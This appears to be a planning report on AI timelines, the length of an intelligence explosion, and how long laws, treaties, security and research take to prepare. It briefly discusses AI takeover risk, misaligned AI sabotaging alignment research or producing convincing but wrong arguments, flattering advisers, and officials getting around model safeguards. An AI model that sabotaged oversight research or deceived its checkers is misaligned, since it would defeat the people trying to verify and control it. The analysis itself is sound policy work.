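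The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. LEAP experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected the 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark to reach 3.4 hours by December. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

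These misses largely share one cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters, including Todd, expected it to fall back at least partway to the older trend. The same forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their record is therefore a good reason to expect well-specified abilities sooner than the panels forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect a transformed economy sooner.

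People inside AI companies expect faster progress than outsiders. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories.

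Neither AI company insiders nor superforecasters deserve all of a planner's trust. Insiders see the next models before anyone else, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, credits company leaders with this advantage. But people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to take a job building it, and their shares are worth more if they are right. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputations by forecasting near-term political events, and 80,000 Hours doubts that this skill carries over to something as new as AGI.

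### Ord's case for broad timelines

In an early 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that well-informed people from several fields still disagree. Someone who names a narrow range of dates despite this must think it very unlikely that a peer who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, when between equals the peer should see it more clearly about half the time.

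The experts are also unsure themselves. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions were so wide that they overlapped a great deal. In the published estimates that Epoch AI collected that year, every 80% interval covered at least fifty years.

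Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He last gave a forecast in a July 2026 interview, with the same median and roughly the same interval. That was before the Millennium Prize result and METR's report on Anthropic.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much each part of Ord's case contributes to the spread. The variance of a pool of forecasts has two components:

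total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means.

Across all the LEAP questions analysed, disagreement between experts and the experts' own uncertainty each made up about half of the total variance. If the same holds for AI dates, a planner who ignored the disagreement and used one typical expert's forecast instead of the whole pool would halve the variance, but the standard deviation would still be about 70% as large (√0.5 ≈ 0.71).

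In the July interview, Ord also listed fourteen mistakes that people make about timelines. Five concern how they state and compare forecasts: quoting one year without error bars, dismissing experts who dissent, using the same word for different milestones, forecasting what could happen instead of what will, and treating intelligence as practical capability. Another seven concern the evidence. People assume that AI research is only programming, or only "hill-climbing", which means trying small changes and keeping those that raise a score. They treat the current benchmark as the last one, extend trends without knowing where the finish line is, and expect money and chips to keep growing at the same rate. They also expect every capability to arrive together and trust how impressive a model seems. The last two concern decisions: treating ignorance as permission to carry on as usual, and choosing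 the plan that minimises regret.

Some of these warnings come with specific reasons. Companies increased computing power quickly in part by moving existing chip capacity to AI, which they can't do forever. Ord also points out that an AI learning to run a profitable café by reinforcement learning would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. But almost all seven mistakes about evidence make AI look closer than it is. A planner who used the list to correct a forecast would therefore nearly always move it later, even though the forecasts Todd scored mostly needed to be moved earlier.

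### The forecasts of November 2026

Within three weeks of METR's report, several well-known people stated new forecasts. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made one of the larger changes. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how the results in mathematics changed his mind. Ord had written that there was very little evidence that current systems could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He expects persistence on well-defined problems to be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it.

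Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the most alarming figures. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continue at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

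Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thought others were only now making changes that the companies' statements had justified months earlier.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli publicly endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). That step may need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's speed-up.

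Erdil and Kokotajlo both took part in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) at the end of the month. The table gives each person's forecast with its date and milestone.

| Forecaster | Date in November 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 13th | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | 16th | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, if development does not slow |
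| Mowshowitz | 18th | A SAR in 2027 somewhat less likely than not; surprising if nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |
| Tadepalli | 22nd | TED-AI unlikely by the end of 2027 |
| Erdil | 27th | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Kokotajlo | 27th | More than a 50% chance of the same explosion before 2029 |

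Patel calls his milestone superintelligence, but it is close to TED-AI and much easier to reach than the systems Christiano describes, which people would have very little chance of controlling. Mowshowitz and Tadepalli are also forecasting different milestones, so both could be right.

Other critics dispute less of the forecast than the headlines suggest. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) accepts more of the claims about where AI is heading than of those about how fast and how far it will go. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. A planner can add little to a distribution from doubts like this.

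### Does the disagreement still justify a wide spread?

Disagreement between forecasters is a reason for doubt when they have seen the same evidence. The LEAP experts answered in spring and Ord in July, before the year's most important evidence appeared. Averaging their dates with those from November's forecasts would treat them as if they had considered that evidence and found it unconvincing.

Forecasts can go out of date quickly, and Ord's is an example. His interval starts at 3 years, which leaves only a 10% chance of transformative AI before about early 2029. In November, Erdil, a leading sceptic whom Ord had used as his example of long timelines, gave about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. A wide distribution can still put too little probability on the years that matter most, since Ord's is wider than almost anyone's but now gives the next two years less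 probability than Erdil does.

People who have seen the new evidence still disagree, but less than before. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and something over 50% was not huge, and that either figure justified a serious plan. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, whereas Ord's essay had quoted him as saying 2045 for the full automation of remote work. His forecast has moved towards the shorter ones but is still later than they are. As Tadepalli says, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens after AI research is automated. METR's report contains almost nothing on that.

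Some forecasters have said in advance how new evidence would change their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, fitting the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose only to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The study's figures don't show whether those forecasters see large obstacles beyond the research itself or had not fully thought through the assumption.

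### Are the experts independent?

The November forecasters relied on the same evidence and on one another. Lifland and Patel both started from METR's report, and Christiano cited it too. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay. The day after Christiano's interview appeared, Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, cited it as a further reason for shortening his own timelines. It is sensible to learn from well-informed people, but this overlap makes the four short forecasts much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

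A standard formula shows how much less. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Five people with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2. Adding more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of several hundred is worth about two independent people.

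The correlations here are invented, since nobody has measured them for forecasts of superintelligence. The misses that Todd found suggest that the correlations are high, among slow forecasters as much as among fast ones. Because experts can all make the same error, the spread between their forecasts may understate the true uncertainty. Disagreement is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty, which weakens Ord's argument, but his conclusion holds up better because correcting the measure makes the distribution wider.

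### Does a wide spread hide information?

Ord suggests that a policymaker who had Kokotajlo's distribution properly explained to them might conclude that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen". Ord concedes that this undersells the distribution, which put a 28% chance on transformative AI arriving during the current presidential term, 35% on the next term and 13% on the one after. Those probabilities are quite informative, and the interval "2027 to after 2050" leaves them out.

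An interval is therefore a poor summary for planning, even if it is honest. Two forecasters could both say "3 to 100 years" while one gives a 15% chance of arrival within five years and the other gives 45%. The first would probably start a five-year project that the second would hesitate to start. Planners should ask forecasters how likely superintelligence is to arrive before each of their measures would be ready.

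### A worked mixture

Suppose that at the start of December 2026 a planner takes one short and one long forecast for TED-AI. If S(t) is the chance of arrival within t years on the short forecast, L(t) the chance on the long one, and w the weight on the short one, the combined chance is

P(T ≤ t) = w × S(t) + (1 − w) × L(t).

In this example, the short forecast gives a 50% chance within one year, 80% within five and 90% within fifteen. The 50% is the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for TED-AI before 2028, and the 80% and 90% are invented. The long forecast gives 1%, 8% and 25% for the same periods. The 25% is roughly what the LEAP answers imply, though the panel's milestone differs from TED-AI, and the 1% and 8% are invented.

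| Weight on the short forecast | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 38% |
| 50% | 26% | 44% | 58% |
| 60% | 30% | 51% | 64% |
| 80% | 40% | 66% | 77% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Each extra ten percentage points of weight on the short forecast raises the chance of TED-AI by about 5 points within one year, 7 within five years and 6.5 within fifteen years. The one-year chance grows most in relative terms. Raising the weight from 20% to 80% nearly quadruples it but only doubles the fifteen-year chance. Even a planner who gives the short forecast a weight of only 20% gets an 11% chance of TED-AI within a year, almost all of it from that forecast.

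The weights should reflect how well each line of reasoning predicted events, and not how many people hold it. If the short forecaster had given a chance a to what was then observed, and the long forecaster a chance b, the new weight on the short forecast is

w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b).

In August, Kokotajlo gave slightly less than a 4% chance to an AI speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied in November. Suppose the long forecaster would have given 1%. The ratio of about 4 to 1 turns equal weights into 80% and 20%, even though both forecasters were surprised, and raises the one-year chance from 26% to 40%. If Tadepalli is right that the evidence has little bearing on the step from a SAR to TED-AI, it should move the weights on a TED-AI forecast less. A ratio of 1.5 to 1, for example, would give weights of 60% and 40% and a one-year chance of 30%.

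A planner should average the two forecasts' probabilities rather than their median dates. The short forecast has a median of one year from now, and the long one has a median of around 2057, based on the panel's answers. Averaging those medians gives late 2042, but averaging the probabilities with equal weight gives a 50% chance of arrival by about 2036. Even 2036 is a bad year to plan around, because superintelligence has little more than a 1% chance of arriving that year, compared with a 26% chance in the next twelve months.

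## Estimate how long the transition will last and what can be left until then

A planner needs to know how long the transition to superintelligence will last, as well as when AI will automate AI research, because the transition's length determines how much work can wait until it begins. Over several years, governments could see the dangers emerge and use AI to help deal with them, but four months might be too short for a legislature to finish even one bill.

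### What sets the length

Even once AI does the research, two things hold recursive self-improvement back. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and chip factories and data centres are slow to build. Forecasters therefore often ask how far a company could get by improving software on the chips it already has. A self-sustaining acceleration from software improvements alone is called a software intelligence explosion.

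Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles software, which supplies more than enough labour for the next doubling. If r is less than 1, the extra labour doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty of research, and progress slows.

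Two researchers at Forethought turned this condition into a forecast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the formula

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p describes how much extra researchers help. Their central assumptions imply a p of 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by only 23%. Some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work, and all of them compete for the same computing power.

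If r = 2, the exponent is 0.3 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.15, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If r = 0.5, the exponent is 0.3, so each doubling takes 23% longer.

The formula also needs a starting pace. Davidson and Houlden start counting when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs thinking 30 times as fast, which is a somewhat lower threshold than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). That is 900 times as much labour, but a simple calculation that allows for duplication and limited computing power gives only a 15-fold speed-up in software progress. Estimates based on surveys of researchers ranged from 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8-fold, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. Software had been doubling about every three months, so at 8 times that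 pace the first doubling would take 11 days.

The table applies the formula to 24 doublings, which equal three years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. That is about how long it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% longer | About 20 years |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 17 months |
| 1 | The same | 9 months |
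| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 10% shorter | 3½ months |

The transition can be short even if progress doesn't accelerate. With r = 0.8, progress slows from the first day, but three years of progress still fit into 17 months because the starting pace is so high. Over much of this range, the starting pace matters as much as r. If the initial speed-up were 2 instead of 8, every time in the table would be four times as long.

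The table leaves out the limit on how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden guess that this limit is 6 to 16 years of progress away, and they lower r steadily as software approaches it. If software starts at r = 1.2 and can double 40 more times, r drops below 1 after seven doublings, and the 24 doublings take 11 months instead of 6.

After running many simulations with different inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 40% chance of that much in four months. They put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at about 20%. They also estimate about a 20% chance that the intelligence explosion will be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, which was eight months from a superhuman coder to an AI researcher far better than any human.

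They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that nobody pauses to check that a new system is safe or legal, so the transition could take longer than the model estimates. It also assumes that the company gets no new chips, so the transition could be shorter. If Cotra is right that Anthropic is already finding better algorithms two to three times as fast, part of the initial speed-up may already have happened, and full automation might increase the current pace by less than the factor of 8.

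### How much anyone knows about the returns

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from computer vision, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. A moderate error in any one of these five adjustments could put r below 1.

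A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is also close to 1. Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one, which implies that enough first-year students could do the work of the researcher who led OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI must get cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do, and it must keep taking over tasks that only people could do. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people hold up the research, and if it only takes over more tasks, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more of them.

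For the first condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, both in logarithmic units per year:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07,

with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the second, which relies on METR's time horizons, the return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

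Tadepalli's model doesn't cover the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments stops the explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, abundant AI labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception fairly implausible.

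The first model estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had shifted their spending towards it, as they would if one could replace the other. The second model counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. The cost of those experiments had risen faster than wages, but companies spent more on them anyway. The estimated elasticity was about zero, which means extra labour is useless without more experiments.

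The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and 27 data points are too few to settle that. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic counts against an elasticity of zero, although extra computing power for experiments may explain part of the speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1.

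A planner should therefore allow for both a transition of a few months and one of several years. The evidence doesn't justify treating either as the default.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked what happens to the rest of the world when AI can do research. They estimated that AI labour was growing about 25-fold a year, tenfold from efficiency and 2.5-fold from more chips, while human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. Once AI research effort equals human research effort, AI determines how fast the total grows.

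They define a century of progress as what the world would achieve in a hundred years at the recent rate. To fit that into a decade, research effort would have to roughly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level. This estimate allows for duplicated work and harder problems. In their conservative scenario, which has no software explosion, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. That would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress in the decade if research required only thinking.

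Research also requires laboratories, trials and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these would slow research, but still expect a century's worth of progress in under ten years. Some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few physical experiments. In others, abundant AI labour could design better experiments and get more out of old data. Drug trials and particle physics would speed up least.

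"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what this would mean for governments by imagining the century after 1925 happening in ten years. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the US government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

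A faster transition would cause trouble because people and institutions would not speed up as much as everything else. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the committee reviewing Pfizer's vaccine for the US Food and Drug Administration met almost a month after the trial results came out. The agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, however quickly the scientists work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this mismatch to produce a series of "grand challenges", decisions with large consequences that are hard to reverse. AI might take over, a small group might use AI to seize a country, or new weapons might spread before anyone has a defence. Other challenges concern the rights of digital minds, ownership of resources in space, and AI that floods public debate with persuasive falsehoods.

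### Which problems can wait

An obvious objection to preparing for most of this list now is that people should work only on alignment. If superintelligence is misaligned and takes over, the other preparations will have been pointless, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems better than people can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is right for some problems. Their test can be written as a comparison of dates. Let h be the date when good enough AI help arrives, d the time the work then takes, s the date the problem strikes, and c the date the chance to prevent it closes. The problem can wait only if

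h + d is earlier than both s and c.

A problem can arise too early because AI that can cause it is developed before AI that can solve it. For example, persuasive AI may damage public debate before anyone has AI that can help govern it.

The chance to act can also end long before the problem arises. Countries are setting precedents on autonomous weapons now, and these may shape how many drones they build later. Replacing the head of a government or company can take years. Employees of AI companies can influence their employers by threatening to leave, but will lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them, but the winner would have no reason to offer that deal afterwards.

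Work done now can also bring h forward for the people who need the help. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, civil servants in sensitive jobs in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best public models. Approving secure systems and training staff would give them AI advice sooner. Developers' choices matter too, because an adviser that flatters politicians or helps them grab power is worse than none. If only a few company leaders have access to superintelligent advice, the rest of society will find it hard to hold them to account.

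The test gives different answers for three concrete problems:

- **Finding new drugs.** Searching for candidates by hand can mostly wait, because AI would soon overtake the results and no opportunity closes in the meantime. The exception is drugs that would help patients before then. Changing the rules for clinical trials can't wait in the same way, since the trials may become the slowest step.
- **Preventing a seizure of power.** This fails on both dates. People could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country, and would then control whatever came later. Almost everyone might support safeguards now, but the people who stand to gain will resist once they know who they are.
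- **Dividing up space.** Most of this can wait if countries first agree to launch no missions beyond the Solar System for the time being. That agreement can't wait, because the first to leave could claim whole star systems permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost sixty years.

As the drug and space examples show, a planner can often split a problem and do only the urgent part now.

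### Can AI do the preparation?

The strongest reason to wait is that much more labour will become available. On Davidson and Houlden's definition, a company with 1,000 researchers would gain 30,000 AIs thinking at 30 times human speed, equal to 900,000 researchers. If it used 1% of that labour for preparation, it would do 9,000 researcher-years of work in a year. A field of 1,000 people would need nine years to do as much, and later systems would be more numerous and more capable. Bostrom also assumes that safety research will progress quickly once there is an advanced system to study.

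Diverting AIs from capabilities research to preparation might also slow software progress only modestly. With p at 0.3, moving half of them would slow it by about 19%, because the second half of such a large workforce adds much less than the first. A company in a close race might still refuse to accept that slowdown.

People can't leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because they have to solve alignment before they can build one. They could ask earlier AI systems to do the research, but a misaligned system could sabotage it, and an aligned one could produce arguments that look convincing but are wrong. People would therefore have to check the work. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the research, checking the 9,000 researcher-years would take 900 people a year of full-time work. Other AIs could do the checking, but people would then have to trust those AIs.

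AI may also be weakest at the work that is hardest to check. Models did badly when METR tested them on designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, and research on how to control AI requires much of both. Developing ways to test AI research now could therefore be very valuable for the time it takes, because it determines how much of AI's later work people can use.

The other difficulty is that institutions don't speed up when the labour does. Suppose a treaty takes three years, one for analysis and drafting and two for negotiation, votes and ratification. If AI does the first part a hundred times as fast, it takes less than four days, but the treaty still takes two years. AI could suggest better compromises and perhaps shorten the talks, but governments still have to decide whether to accept them. An 11-month transition would end before they finished the treaty.

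AI labour is a good reason to put off technical work whose results people can check quickly, but not work that needs consent, new laws or trained officials.

### If the transition is far off

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher who has long criticised short timelines, doubts that any of this is close. In 2025 Fodor objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison of growth rates assumes that AI researchers get better computers every year but human researchers don't. Extending the trends is also risky, because slower progress in algorithms would probably lead companies to invest less in chips. The evidence they cited for a software explosion came from a few narrow fields, such as computer vision and programs for solving logic problems. Fodor also thought that they inferred far too much from benchmarks, and expected AI to change most workplaces over decades.

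Events have weakened some of Fodor's critique. Fodor knew of no case in which a language model had significantly accelerated science, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. The doubts about narrow evidence still apply to every estimate of r, and AI's slow effects on employment and GDP so far fit Fodor's view of adoption. One of the paper's two authors conceded in reply that a software explosion was not guaranteed, put its probability at perhaps 40%, and denied that the paper had predicted AGI by 2030.

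MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare anyway. They argue that much of the work would waste little if the explosion never comes, and that people who wait for certainty will start too late. Their argument is convincing for training officials or drafting emergency rules, but less so for expensive measures, where the probability matters. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%. At that probability, a measure that could be ready in time and would be worth 100 units in an explosion, but nothing otherwise, justifies spending up to 20 units.

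## Compare the time left with the time each preparation needs

The basic test requires each measure's preparation time, d, as well as a forecast of the deadline. Large projects usually overrun, so past cases are a better guide to d than the schedules in new proposals. In the cases below, d runs from the first formal proposal to the day the measure could change somebody's behaviour, which may be years after politicians announce a deal.

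### Laws

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. That date was five years and three months after the proposal.

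The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it came out nineteen months before ChatGPT. The European Parliament adopted its version of those rules in June 2023, and the process took a little over three years from then. The last two years were a phase-in period after the Act became law, which legislators could have shortened if they were in a hurry.

The United States started later and moved faster at first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks without human help. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House changed course after months of dismissing national-security worries about AI. On 23 July, six members of the House introduced a bill to oversee frontier models (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight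 of Advanced AI*, 2026). The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the time from discussion draft to bill at seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

The bill then slowed. In mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to pass anything before the November midterms was essentially gone.

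In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three serious bills that existed by 4 December and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress had passed it on 4 December, most of it would have taken effect in June 2028. Allowing a year for it to pass, which is optimistic for a discussion draft with one Republican backer, moves that date to mid-2029.

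The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with new models. That agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster than a new industry of private assessors, but either would need money and trained staff before the requirement had much effect.

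### Treaties and verification

In November 1981, Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, and it entered into force in June 1988, six and a half years after the proposal. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that they had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the treaty's deadline of June 1991.

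Political disagreement took up most of those years. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. Once Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to treat these missiles separately from other weapons, the two sides finished in about nine months. New START, a later nuclear treaty, took only 22 months from the presidents' decision to negotiate until it entered into force, partly because both countries already knew how to run the inspections it built on.

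An AI treaty would have no such inspections to build on. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including several chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. Most signatories are not arms control experts, but they know what their own companies could show an inspector today. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China reach an agreement only in 2029.

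No one has finished building tools for verifying an AI agreement, so we don't know how long it takes. The nearest precedent is the detection of underground nuclear tests. An international group of scientists began work on a shared seismic network in 1976, and the treaty that would use it opened for signature in 1996. Governments were in no hurry for most of those twenty years, so a well-funded effort could go much faster. The table below uses an estimate of three years. Three years would be optimistic if inspectors needed special features built into AI chips, because manufacturers would have to design the chips and data centres would have to install them.

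### Security and research

Theft is a danger because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal the weights and defined five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet reach it and that AI companies would need help from national-security agencies to do so.

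No company has completed this work either, so how long it would take is a guess. The table assumes five years from a firm decision, since the work would probably involve new hardware, isolated buildings and checks on suppliers. Three years or seven would be about as easy to defend. The security requirements also change during the work, because models like Mythos give attackers new abilities.

Research fields are easier to date. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, set out a programme for the field in March 2020. Anthropic first included the field's methods in the safety tests for a new model in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That took five and a half years, even with talented people and growing budgets, and it produced one useful source of evidence about a model,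 not a guarantee that the model is safe.

| Preparation | Counted from | Counted to | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 5¼ years | EU AI Act |
| US frontier AI law | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Most measures in effect | 18 months, plus perhaps a year to pass | Hashim and colleagues for the 18 months; the year is assumed |
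| Arms-control treaty | Proposal, November 1981 | In force, June 1988 | 6½ years | INF Treaty |
| Security against the most capable states | Firm decision | Working protection | 5 years | Assumed; RAND describes the target |
| Tools to verify an AI agreement | Funded start | Tools inspectors can use | 3 years | Assumed; the seismic precedent took 20 |
| New research field | Founding essay, March 2020 | First use in a model's safety tests, September 2025 | 5½ years | *Zoom In*; Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

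These measures differ in importance, and a single case of each is weak evidence for a forecast. But all the completed cases took more than five years. Of the two shortest entries, one is a guess and the other is for a bill that has not passed.

### When governments act in weeks

Governments can also move much faster than this. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June, asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order described this as voluntary. The legal journal Just Security noted that a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute, existing or new, and that courts would have stopped one without it.

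A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a government directive to cut off access to them for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) confirms the order and adds that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. By 1 July, the Commerce Department was giving permission to switch the models back on, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

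The government could act this quickly because it used an existing law, treating access to the models as an export. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of export controls. The government also had to deal with only one company, whose customers reached the models through its own servers, and nobody needed to build or inspect anything.

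Italy's data-protection authority had used a similar approach in 2023. At the end of March it used privacy law that had applied since 2018 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later after making changes.

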